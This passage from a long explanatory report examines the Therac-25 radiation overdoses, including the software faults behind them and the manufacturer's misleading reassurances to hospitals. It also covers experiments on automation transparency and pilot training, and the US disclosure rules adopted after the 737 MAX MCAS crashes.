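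AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mainly on software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying the figure.

A normal treatment delivers about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The patients received far more.

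| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose, in rads | What AECL told the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Kennestone, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | The machine could not fire electrons without spreading the beam properly |
| 26 July 1985 | Ontario Cancer Foundation, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | It suspected a faulty switch, and its changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer |
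| December 1985 | Yakima Valley Memorial, Washington | Unknown, but probably much lower than in 1987 | Neither the machine nor an operator's error could have caused the injury, and there had apparently been no similar cases |
| 21 March 1986 | East Texas Cancer Center, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | An overdose was impossible and, as the hospital's physicist recalled it, AECL knew of no others |
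| 11 April 1986 | East Texas Cancer Center | About 25,000, from AECL's later test | It confirmed the fault after the physicist had reproduced it |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima Valley Memorial | 8,000 to 10,000 | It found a second fault and sent all users instructions for avoiding it |

Both patients at Tyler died from their overdoses, and the second Yakima patient died from complications related to his. The patient at Kennestone lost her breast and the use of her arm.

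The first Yakima case shows how a manufacturer's reassurance can mislead careful users. The patient had an unusual striped burn on her hip. The staff considered her chemotherapy as a cause and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They also asked AECL, which sent two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not be responsible. The hospital had already received the company's claim that the changes made after Hamilton had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". The hospital's physicist later wrote that after such an improvement, the staff did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned. They recorded the cause of the burn as unknown.

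When AECL wrote to Yakima on 24 February 1986, it had known for almost seven months about the patient injured in Hamilton. It may have considered that case different because it blamed a switch that it had since modified. But its engineers had never managed to make the switch fail, and it had told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was not sure of the cause. If AECL had described the Hamilton injury, the Yakima hospital could have judged for itself how similar the cases were. After the Hamilton injury, AECL had also written to US users asking them to check the turntable's position by eye, without mentioning that anyone had been hurt.

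What AECL knew about the Kennestone accident is less clear. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, called the company soon afterward to ask whether the beam could reach a patient without spreading. AECL later told the FDA that it first learned of the injury from a lawsuit in March 1986. But the patient had filed the suit in November 1985, and the physicist at Tyler reported that AECL received official notice the same month. FDA investigators thought the company had no system for following up suspected accidents. That could explain why AECL made little of Still's call, but not why its staff told Tyler they knew of no overdoses when the company had already issued a recall after the one in Hamilton.

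### "Malfunction 54"

On 21 March 1986 a technician at Tyler entered a patient's treatment data and noticed that she had typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron. She corrected it and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine listed this only as a "dose input 2" error, and the hospital's manuals contained no further explanation. An AECL technician later testified that the message meant the dose had been either too high or too low.

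The patient had received a massive overdose of radiation. The operator's screen showed 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested, because the Therac-25's detectors gave a low reading when the beam was too intense for them to measure. The display also classed the fault as a "treatment pause", the less serious of two kinds of stop, so she pressed a key to continue. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

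Her response made sense given what she knew. The machine often stopped for minor reasons, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Her instructors had told her that the Therac-25 had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. An FDA reviewer found nothing in the manuals to suggest that these error codes could mean danger to a patient.

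In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose-rate fault. AECL instead let technicians press the key to continue up to three times, down from five. A full shutdown might have spared the Tyler patient the second exposure.

### How a physicist reproduced the fault

AECL sent engineers to Tyler, but they could not reproduce the message and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same technician made the same correction, saw "Malfunction 54" again and heard her patient moaning for help.

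Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, immediately took the machine out of service and worked with the technician, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They discovered that the error depended on how fast the data was edited. After some practice, Hager could produce the message whenever he wanted. An AECL engineer called the next day and said he could not reproduce it. When Hager explained how fast the typing had to be, AECL produced a similar fault on its own machine.

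The fault developed in the following steps:

1. The technician finished entering the data and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that data entry was complete.
2. It began to set a series of magnets for the chosen type of beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. It should have kept checking for changes during those eight seconds, but because of a programming error it checked only while setting the first magnet.
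4. If the technician changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen before the magnets were ready, the screen showed the new mode and another part of the program could move the turntable to match it. The beam kept the old settings.

After a change from X-rays to electrons, the machine could fire at X-ray strength with no target or filter in the way. Only fast typing triggered the fault, so experienced technicians were the most likely to trigger it. AECL had made fast entry easier after users complained that typing the data took too long.

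The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped whenever new students started using the machine. After hearing about Tyler, he traced this to the unusual ways students edited the data. The Therac-20's protective circuits had stopped the beam each time, so for years the staff had seen only a minor electrical problem they could not explain.

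### The counter that returned to zero

The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. While a technician prepared a treatment, the program ran a set-up routine repeatedly, often several hundred times. On each pass it added one to a number, and another routine checked the turntable only if that number was not zero.

AECL's programmer had stored this number in one byte of memory, which can hold values only from 0 to 255. When the program added one to 255, the result was

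255 + 1 → 0,

so on every 256th pass the program skipped the check. On 17 January 1987 the technician pressed the "set" button at that moment, while the turntable was still in the position with the mirror. The machine fired at full strength with no target in place and no magnets spreading the beam. AECL corrected the error by storing a fixed number other than zero on every pass.

An FDA official thought this fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident too. Leveson and Turner regard that as speculation, because nobody can now determine what caused the first three overdoses. If the official was right, AECL repaired a switch in 1985 but left the fault that caused the accident in place for another 18 months.

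### Users begin to compare notes

For most of this period, hospitals learned about accidents mainly by talking to one another. After the Tyler overdoses, Therac-25 users formed a group and met at the annual conference of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. According to the meeting notes, everyone complained about the lack of information. AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to "spread rumors" and had no policy of keeping things quiet. The group began a newsletter, in which Still listed eight major problems he had found with the Kennestone machine.

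On 15 April 1986 AECL wrote to all users about the Tyler fault, telling them to stop using the key that moved the cursor back up the screen, remove its cap and tape over the contacts. The FDA ruled that the letter was inadequate because it described neither the defect nor the danger, and made AECL write again. The FDA's standard was stricter than the one the FAA applied to the 737 MAX in November 2018, when the FAA issued a directive telling pilots which switches to use without naming MCAS.

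Even a good warning could not replace a repair. AECL was still working on its corrective plan when the second Yakima accident occurred, nine months after Tyler. Its quality assurance manager said that the changes already planned would have prevented the accident. In February 1987 the FDA and Canadian officials had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine, and most could not resume it until August.

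AECL and regulators from both countries attended the users' second meeting, in March 1987. The participants reviewed all six accidents and agreed on a list of changes in a day. Several of these changes became part of the final plan, which added hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software. AECL refused to give users the source code and said that independent evaluation of the software might not be possible.

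### Why the manufacturer sees the pattern first

A rough calculation shows why a single hospital could not easily detect the problem. The six accidents took place over about 1.6 years. If all 11 machines were in use throughout, the average time between accidents on any one machine was

(11 × 1.6) ÷ 6 ≈ 3 years.

AECL supplied and serviced all the Therac-25 radiation therapy machines, and the average time between overdoses across them was just over three months. A hospital saw one strange burn, which it could attribute to the patient's illness or to a heating pad, while AECL could have seen three within seven months, all involving a machine that it believed could not give an overdose.

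Someone at the company still had to put the reports together to see the pattern, and AECL apparently had no one assigned to do that. It also had a reason to prefer other explanations, because admitting a fault would have exposed it to lawsuits and lost sales. People outside the manufacturer can sometimes see a pattern too. Staff at the NRC and the Tennessee Valley Authority recognised the problem at Davis-Besse, and hospital physicists did much of the investigation of the Therac-25. But Hager reproduced the first fault only after two patients at his own hospital had received overdoses, and Borger found it in the Therac-20 only after hearing about Tyler.

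When a manufacturer reassures users, it also receives less evidence of failures. A technician who believes an overdose is impossible will treat an error message as a nuisance, and a hospital that has ruled out the machine as the cause will stop investigating. Neither will send another report, and the manufacturer may take the lack of reports as proof that the machine is safe.

### What the law now requires users and manufacturers to report

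Before Three Mile Island, Part 21 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations already required suppliers to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. The commission's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* (1979) records an investigation that autumn into whether Babcock & Wilcox had broken the rule. The rule applies more easily to a cracked pipe than to a missing instruction, and a report to the regulator would not by itself have changed what operators at other plants did.

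Later arrangements more directly address the failure to share the lesson of Davis-Besse. US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979 to share operating experience between plants. Since 1984 the NRC has also required plants to file public reports on significant events, including safety system failures. As of 2025, plants normally had 60 days to file.

In 1985, US rules required manufacturers and importers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, but did not require hospitals to do so. In 1989 the head of Congress's audit office testified that the FDA heard of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. As of 2025, a hospital had 10 working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer,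 or a serious injury to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then generally had 30 days to report to the FDA, or five working days if it had to act to prevent a serious public danger. The FDA publishes these reports in a database, but the reporting rule does not require anyone to send them to other hospitals that use the device.

The 1990 law would have covered the injury at Kennestone, which the FDA apparently learned of only after the Tyler accidents. A report from Yakima in early 1986 would have been less certain. Hospitals have to report when they have reason to think a device may have contributed to an injury, and AECL had just given the Yakima staff two pages of reasons to think its machine had not.

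Leveson and Turner describe a stronger requirement that the US Air Force placed on contractors who built its space systems. The contractors had to give users and operators a report on the system's hazards, with a record of safety-related failures in testing and on earlier missions, including failures of other systems with similar hardware. They had to keep the record up to date for as long as the system was in use. Under a rule like that, Yakima would have received an account of the Hamilton injury before it asked about its own patient.

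## Does telling operators more make them perform better?

In experiments, people who know more about their automation usually work better with it, but the benefit depends a lot on how they get the information. They can read a description before they use a system, watch a display that shows what it is doing, or practise dealing with its failures. Descriptions affect what people believe about a system and how far they trust it. Displays help people follow good advice more than they help them reject bad advice. Practice made the largest difference. In a surprise test, nine of ten pilots who had trained with unpredictable failures landed on the runway, compared with two of ten who had trained with predictable ones.

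### Reading about a system beforehand

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at the driver's chosen speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. For an experiment published in 2013, researchers selected 51 people from 396 applicants, divided them into three matched groups and gave each group a different description of the system. One description listed everything that could go wrong, an idealised one mentioned no failures, and a third included extra failures that never happened. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks, while the researchers tracked their mental models of the system and their trust in it.

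Drivers who started with an incomplete or incorrect description of the system gradually came to understand it realistically, according to *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation on drivers and automation. But the more effort revising their ideas took, the less they trusted and accepted the system. Descriptions that left out the system's failures raised trust only at first, and trust then fell steadily as drivers ran into limits they hadn't been told about.

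The drivers worked out the truth for themselves only because they encountered the system's limits in the simulator. A pilot flying a 737 MAX with two working sensors would almost never have seen MCAS act, so experience would not have made up for what the manual left out. The researchers measured beliefs and trust, but a driver with accurate beliefs can still brake too late.

Even a temporary rise in trust could be dangerous. In an experiment on highly automated driving, people who began with more trust spent less time watching the road and more time on other activities. A driver who has read an idealised description of the automation may therefore not be watching the road when it first fails.

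*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) came closer to testing performance. It studied 26 drivers, some of whom already used adaptive cruise control, in a critical situation in which the system failed. The users' reactions depended on their mental models, while their trust in the system had no detectable effect. With so few drivers, the study could easily have missed an effect of trust. Drivers who understood the system well may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as general skill. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues warn that many drivers have only a rudimentary mental model and trust the device too much. A later study, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed 15 newcomers to cruise control in a real car, but it examined how people learn rather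 than how they cope with a failure.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested a short explanation on 72 psychology students, who steered a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an automated adviser. The adviser was right on 28 of the 32 occasions when a turn was needed. The students had learned rules that favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship. In an earlier experiment, students had followed correct advice to turn left, against the rules, only 48 per cent of the time. Pharmer and colleagues told their students that the adviser had already taken the rules into account, and these students followed such advice 61 per cent of the time. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68 per cent of the time instead of 85.

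The explanation may not account for all of the improvement. The adviser in the earlier experiment had in fact ignored the rule, so the researchers changed both the adviser and what they said about it. They also compared two groups tested at different times. The students learned which factors the adviser weighed but not how it combined them, so the result still fits the view that operators need to know what their automation takes into account and can do without the engineering details.

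### Watching the automation at work

Researchers call automation transparent if its display shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments published between 2000 and January 2021 that compared more and less transparent versions of a system. About half were military, and most of those involved drones or support for ground troops.

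Transparency tended to help when people had to judge the automation's proposals, or supervise it and step in when necessary. It made people better at telling correct proposals from incorrect ones in three experiments, made no difference in others and reduced accuracy in none. Its effect on speed was less consistent. In the experiments that timed responses to proposals, people responded faster with transparency in two, slower in one and no differently in one. Researchers had rarely measured performance when people only watched the automation.

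The experiments most relevant to control rooms are three by Skraaning and Jamieson, who tested licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, displays showed the automation's activity next to the equipment it was controlling, and the system also described its actions in words. Operators responded faster when something went wrong, noticed more deviations and felt less burdened. They rated their own understanding of the situation higher only when spoken messages gave both the failed equipment and the reason it failed, not when the messages gave the equipment alone. These ratings may partly reflect confidence.

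In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the plant from cold while separate screens showed the agent's past and current activities. The screens did not help operators respond to problems, and operators who had them noticed fewer deviations and checked the system less. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the screens drew their attention away from the plant. Similar information had helped when it appeared beside the equipment.

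In a newer experiment, also with professionals, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ships' navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*). In the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Van de Merwe reports that transparency affected awareness and performance in this kind of task but not mental workload, and concludes that operators need insight into an autonomous system's reasoning.

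Meta-analyses of transparency's effect on performance have produced conflicting results. According to Pharmer and colleagues, one by Sargent and colleagues found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, both in normal operation and when the automation failed. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The displays in these experiments range from a battery symbol to a full account of an agent's reasoning, so the average effect is a poor guide to the effect of any particular display. In the nuclear experiments, the same researchers got opposite results from two designs.

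### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Many experiments measure overall accuracy, which can improve even if people catch no more of the automation's errors.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people with a more transparent display accepted 94 per cent of correct recommendations, compared with 88 per cent for those with a less transparent one. Transparency had no overall effect on how often they rejected wrong recommendations. Suppose an adviser is right 80 per cent of the time. The improvement would then raise the share of correct decisions by

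0.80 × (0.94 − 0.88) = 0.048,

or 4.8 percentage points, all of it on occasions when the automation was working properly.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, cite experiments in which displays with more information made people too ready to agree with the automation, so they did not reject more of its errors and sometimes rejected fewer. One possible reason is automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated recommendation instead of looking at the evidence. A detailed explanation can make a recommendation seem well founded even to someone who has not checked it.

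In their own experiment, 73 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles, such as drones, for each of 150 missions. A computer recommended one of the two and was wrong on a fifth of the missions. The basic display showed how much weight the computer gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The fuller display also showed its calculations, so a careful student could see whether it had left out the weather or miscalculated its effect. Previous experiments had found a benefit of 0.43 standard deviations, and the researchers had recruited enough students to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. They found no improvement in accuracy with the fuller display, although students decided faster.

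The researchers hoped that students would pay more attention to the fuller display if they could choose when to see it. The students asked for it on 41 per cent of missions, more often on those they found difficult, but were no more accurate. However, when Tatasciore and colleagues pooled all their experiments with this task, the fuller display improved accuracy and reduced decision time and workload. It therefore probably has a modest and unreliable benefit, even though accuracy did not improve in this experiment.

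Telling people how confident the automation is seems to help less than showing them its reasoning. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that fuller displays made people more accurate, faster and less burdened, but that information about the automation's confidence did not improve accuracy. Pharmer and colleagues got a similar result in a second ship experiment with 56 students, half of whom saw a confidence figure beside each recommendation. The students who saw the figure followed wrong advice 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out that the figures did harm.

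The adviser's confidence ratings were not very informative. On difficult problems it displayed a confidence of 65 to 69 per cent but was right only about 59 per cent of the time. On easy problems it displayed 75 to 80 per cent and was always right. Students could hardly have learned from such a narrow range when to distrust it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against well-designed confidence ratings, but it shows that a manufacturer can add a number to a display without making the display more useful.

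In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), fuller displays improved accuracy for people who were good at controlling their attention but not for those who were worse at it. The researchers suggest this could matter for choosing and training operators. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that extra information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation.

### Practising the failure

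Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working 747 pilots in a realistic simulator, as described in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). All 18 responded correctly when emergencies happened the way they did in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways.

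The pilots knew the right responses, so a longer manual would have taught them little. They had trouble recognizing which emergency they were in. "People don't just have these recognition skills," said Geven, who argued that pilots need to learn them. The researchers did not report checking how surprised the pilots were, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from surprise and how much from the unfamiliar signs.

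If the FAA's Flight Standardization Board evaluates training by testing pilots on each failure just as the manufacturer's course presented it, the pilots may do perfectly and still not recognise the failure in flight.

Another experiment, published in 2018, tested whether different training would help. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers at Delft University of Technology. All practised the same engine and rudder failures over 14 short flights. Ten learned in advance what would fail and what to do about it, then repeated each exercise. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the exercises and varied the wind, the timing and the side of the failure. They told these pilots only that something would go wrong, and explained the fault after the first attempt.

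All the pilots then faced a new situation in which the right engine gradually lost most of its power at take-off and the rudder later almost stopped working. Below about 80 knots, the remaining controls could not counter the engines' uneven thrust. The pilots had to work out, without having been taught, that they should land fast or use little power.

| | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
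|---|---|---|
| Pilots who landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine on slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last part of the flight with usefully uneven throttle | 46% | 18% |
| Pilots' rating of how well they understood the events, out of 5 | 3.95 | 3.10 |
| Average time to name the engine failure, among pilots who did | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |

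Four of the pilots who had practised predictably lost control in the air. Three in that group responded to the loss of control by adding power, which made it worse. If the type of practice had made no difference, and chance alone had decided which 11 of the 20 pilots landed on the runway, the probability of at least nine of them being in the unpredictable group would have been

(450 + 10) ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.003,

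where 167,960 is the number of ways to choose 11 pilots from 20. The other figures in the table suggest why these pilots did better. They were no quicker to name the engine failure, but they made better use of what they knew about the aircraft.

The unpredictable group did no better than the other group in a separate test with a false airspeed reading, a problem that neither had practised. This makes it unlikely that the unpredictable group's pilots were simply better or more used to surprises. It also suggests that varied practice with one kind of failure does not prepare pilots for every other kind.

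Both groups received the same explanation of each fault and flew for about 30 minutes, so the better results did not require a longer session. During practice, the pilots with unpredictable exercises took longer to identify some of the failures, and an instructor might well have thought their training was going badly. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear whether the variety, the order or the delayed explanation mattered most. It is also unknown how long the benefit lasts, because they tested the pilots soon after training.

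Operators can't rehearse every situation. Pilots train to abandon a take-off when an engine fails, for example, but Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* reports that more than 96 per cent of high-speed rejected take-offs in US records had other causes. A high-speed tyre failure is four times as likely as an engine failure, and its effects are harder to predict. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review funded by the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that advanced aircraft can be in too many states for checklists to cover them all. They want pilots to learn to adapt as well as to follow procedures.

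Their argument supports Boeing's preference for a general checklist, but not leaving MCAS out of the manual. Pilots can adapt only if they know what their aircraft can do. The Delft pilots found their own way to land because they understood how engine power, speed and the controls affected one another.

### Does more information overload operators?

Manufacturers are reasonably concerned that operators cannot absorb everything, and Boeing's chief executive cited this concern to explain why the MAX manual omitted MCAS. But having too much to learn in a course is a separate problem from having too much to look at in an emergency.

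Of the 17 experiments on display transparency that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, only two found that it increased mental workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time, and in the other they had more text to read. The remaining experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction, perhaps because people could see information they would otherwise have had to remember or work out.

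These tasks were mostly orderly, however, and people do worse under time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a recommendation about uninhabited vehicles. With less time, they made more mistakes and felt more burdened. The fuller display helped them overall, but did not offset the effects of having less time. Even the shorter limit was three times the four seconds in which Boeing expected pilots to respond to MCAS.

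In one experiment, operators' workload rose and their awareness fell as they supervised more autonomous systems, although workload was lower when the systems were more transparent. This result and the nuclear operators' trouble with separate screens suggest that a new display can take up attention even when everything on it is useful.

Accidents show the same difference between teaching operators something beforehand and giving them more to look at during an emergency. At Three Mile Island, one more alarm might have made things worse, but operators could have learned Dunn's rule about the pumps in training, which would have left them less to work out in a noisy control room.

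A fact can also get lost in a long manual, as the description of automatic thrust restoration did at SAS. That is a good reason to choose carefully what goes in and to put it where readers will look. But a function that can take control of the aircraft needs only a few sentences, so the manual's length is a weaker reason to leave it out. Training costs more than adding those sentences, but the Delft experiment suggests that a company can sometimes make training more effective without adding hours.

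### What operators should receive

The evidence favours a short description that covers a system's failures as well as its normal behaviour. It should state what triggers a function, what the operator will notice when it fails and how to respond. The cruise control experiment shows the drawbacks of an idealised account, and the nuclear operators benefited most from hearing why something had failed. For MCAS, such a description would have covered the bad sensor, the warnings that came with it and the two ways to stop the stabilizer.

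Information for use during operation should appear on the displays operators already watch, next to the equipment it concerns and with a recommended action where possible. Designers also need to test whether a display helps people catch the automation's mistakes, because overall accuracy can improve even if people catch no more of them.

When a failure requires quick recognition or unusual physical skill, operators need to practice handling it as well as read a description. They should encounter it in several forms, sometimes without warning, and with the misleading symptoms that would accompany it in real life. The simulator session that the FAA required before the MAX returned to service provided some of this practice, but pilots knew what the session was about, and Casner's results suggest that knowing this made the failure easier to handle than a real one would be.

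### From the laboratory to a rare emergency

Most participants in these experiments were not operators. Of the 17 studies in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, 12 used students or other people without expertise in the task, and only four used people with relevant experience, including ordinary car drivers. Pharmer's students steered ships on their own computers for course credit. Professionals might make better use of a display because they know the work, or gain less from it because they already know most of what it shows.

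The failures were also far too common. Tatasciore's students received wrong advice about 30 times in a session and had been told to expect some mistakes. The "major" rating that Boeing gave to an unwanted activation of MCAS allows such a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. Over a career of 20,000 hours, the probability that a pilot would meet at least one failure at that rate is

1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.18.

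More than four in five pilots would retire without seeing the failure. A student who has just caught an error is watching for the next one, but a pilot may have last read about the failure years ago.

Small experiments also cannot show that a response is reliable enough. Casner's 18 pilots all handled the familiar emergencies correctly, but even if each pilot had a 15 per cent chance of failing, about one such experiment in 20 would still produce 18 successes. The "major" rating for MCAS required crews to fail no more than about once in 10,000 times. To show this with the usual 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure.

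No manufacturer could run that many simulator sessions for one fault, but a manufacturer can learn a good deal from a few. If a quarter of ordinary crews would fail to recover, a test with ten crews has a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one failure, provided the simulator reproduces all the alarms and nobody tells the crews what is coming.

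## What must aircraft manufacturers now disclose, and has the law worked?

In December 2020, about a month after the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to make manufacturers report any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and to ensure that pilots' manuals describe such systems. If that second requirement had existed in 2016, the FAA could not properly have agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual.

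By September 2026, however, the FAA had apparently still not issued the regulation that would put the reporting duty into practice. Emergencies had revealed two more features of the MAX that its pilots did not know about, and the requirement for manuals does not clearly cover either.

### What manufacturers must tell the FAA

The main disclosure duty is in section 44704(e) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. It applies to companies that hold, or have applied for, a type certificate for a transport category airplane, the FAA's class for airliners and larger business jets. This includes amended certificates like the MAX's. The FAA must require these companies to submit the following information.

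| What the manufacturer must submit | Would this have covered MCAS? |
|---|---|
| Design, intended function and failure modes of any system that, without a crew command, operates a safety-critical function needed to control the aircraft, or otherwise changes its flight path or airspeed | Yes, because MCAS could push the nose down |
| The same details for the autopilot and autothrottle, and how they show the crew which mode they are in | No, because MCAS worked only in manual flight |
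| Any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects, or has concluded, would be hazardous or catastrophic | Not on Boeing's own rating, which was "major" |
| Any handling quality that would fail the FAA's requirements without software to correct it | Yes, and the FAA gives MCAS as an example |
| Safety assessments for uncommanded systems, autopilots and autothrottles, and for anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic | Yes, as an uncommanded system |

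Boeing told some FAA staff about MCAS, so the new duty would mainly have changed how, when and to whom it disclosed the system. Presenting MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim would not have helped Boeing much, because Speed Trim also moves the stabilizer automatically and Boeing would have had to describe all of Speed Trim, including its failure modes. A manufacturer must also give the information to the FAA itself, even when the agency has authorised the manufacturer's own employees to approve the work.

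A manufacturer must also report any new information, or change to the design or analysis, that would materially alter its earlier submissions. This rule would have covered Boeing's March 2016 decision to make MCAS more powerful. It would probably also have covered Boeing's finding that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond could not recover. According to the FAA, a change is material if it could affect an assumption behind the certification, including one about human factors or training, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

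The FAA's interpretation of the most important category has a weakness. Under the statute, a system counts if it changes the flight path without a command, however serious its failure would be. But when the FAA explained the category in 2024, it referred to flight controls, automatic trim and other computer-controlled systems "whose failure or erroneous activation would present a risk rated hazardous or catastrophic". Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", one class below hazardous.

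On a narrow reading of that explanation, a manufacturer that underestimated a function's danger could conclude that it did not have to report the function as an uncommanded system. However, the FAA said its list was not complete, and the statute would take precedence over the FAA's commentary. MCAS would also have fallen under the category for handling that depends on software, but this would not have put it in the manual, because the requirement for manuals applies only to uncommanded systems.

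The Act also leaves out supplemental type certificates, which approve changes to an existing aircraft, often made by a company other than its manufacturer. A firm that added an automatic function under such a certificate would have to meet the ordinary safety rules, but not the Act's duty to disclose the function.

### What the manuals must contain

Paragraph (3) of the same section requires the FAA to ensure that the flight manual and the flight crew operating manual describe how each uncommanded system works and contain "procedures for responding to a failure or aberrant operation".

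This would have ruled out the choice Boeing and the FAA's training group made about MCAS in 2016. Boeing argued that pilots did not need to know about a function that operated far outside normal flight. Paragraph (3) has no exception for functions that pilots will rarely encounter, or for faults that an existing checklist covers. Boeing could have referred pilots to the runaway-stabilizer procedure, but it would still have had to describe MCAS.

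This rule also binds people who sincerely believe that pilots don't need the information, whom a penalty for lying would not cover. Most of those who kept MCAS out of the manual seem to have believed this.

The required description could still be poor. The manufacturer has to tell the FAA how the system can fail, but the manual only has to describe how the system operates and give a procedure. A sentence saying that MCAS moved the stabilizer at high angles of attack, followed by a reference to the existing checklist, might have been enough. It would not have told pilots that one bad sensor could trigger MCAS and set off several other warnings at once, or that extending the flaps would stop it. Paragraph (3) also does not require the manufacturer to put the description where pilots will look for it. The manuals that SAS owned in 1991 described automatic thrust restoration and might well have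 complied.

Paragraph (3) also does not require pilots to practise the procedure, though practice would probably have helped the crew of Ethiopian 302 more than a description.

### Penalties for companies and individuals

A company that knowingly violates the duties on disclosure or manuals faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. In setting the amount, the FAA must consider how serious the violation was, how long the company knew the information without disclosing it, how much it was to blame, its record and its size. The company is entitled to written notice and a hearing.

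The maximum is small compared with what a manufacturer might save. To cancel the $243.6 million that Boeing saved by avoiding simulator training for the MAX, the FAA would have had to impose the full penalty about

$243.6 million ÷ $1 million ≈ 244 times.

The Act does not define how to count violations. Leaving one system out of two manuals could count as two violations, with a maximum total penalty of $2 million. Congress set a penalty of up to $1 million per aircraft for a different offence, presenting an aircraft that does not match its approved design, so penalties for that offence add up much faster.

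The Act leaves intact the FAA's strongest sanction, its power to refuse, amend or revoke a type certificate. A manufacturer would lose far more from a delayed or cancelled certificate than from a fine. But revoking the certificate of an aircraft already in service would also hurt the airlines that fly it, so the threat is most credible before certification.

The penalties for individuals seem designed with Boeing's technical pilots in mind. If someone acting for a manufacturer knowingly makes a false statement about any of the five kinds of information, the FAA must revoke that person's airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade of US pilot licence, and may also impose a civil penalty. An engineer or manager without that certificate faces only the civil penalty.

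These penalties apply to false statements, not to silence. According to the Department of Justice, Boeing's chief technical pilot said nothing about the change to MCAS when an FAA official asked about his simulator session. That omission alone might not have violated the provision for individuals. He later stated that MCAS lay outside the normal operating envelope, which was no longer true. That statement would have been easier to penalise, although the FAA would have had to show that he knew it was false. A jury acquitted him of criminal fraud, but a civil penalty normally requires less proof.

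### Promises about training

Boeing had commercial reasons to keep pilot training short. For example, it had agreed to cut the price of Southwest's aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. Section 44743 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* now bars manufacturers from offering buyers rebates or other financial incentives related to pilot training before the FAA has set the training requirements. Until then, manufacturers may make promises about training only with a clear disclaimer that the FAA has not yet decided. The rule covers new passenger airliners with 30 or more seats and their cargo versions.

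This rule would almost certainly have made the Southwest agreement unlawful. Without the agreement, Boeing would have had one less reason to protect the level B decision. It would still have had others, because airlines prefer an aircraft that their pilots can fly after a short course, and section 44743 does not prevent a manufacturer from trying to build one.

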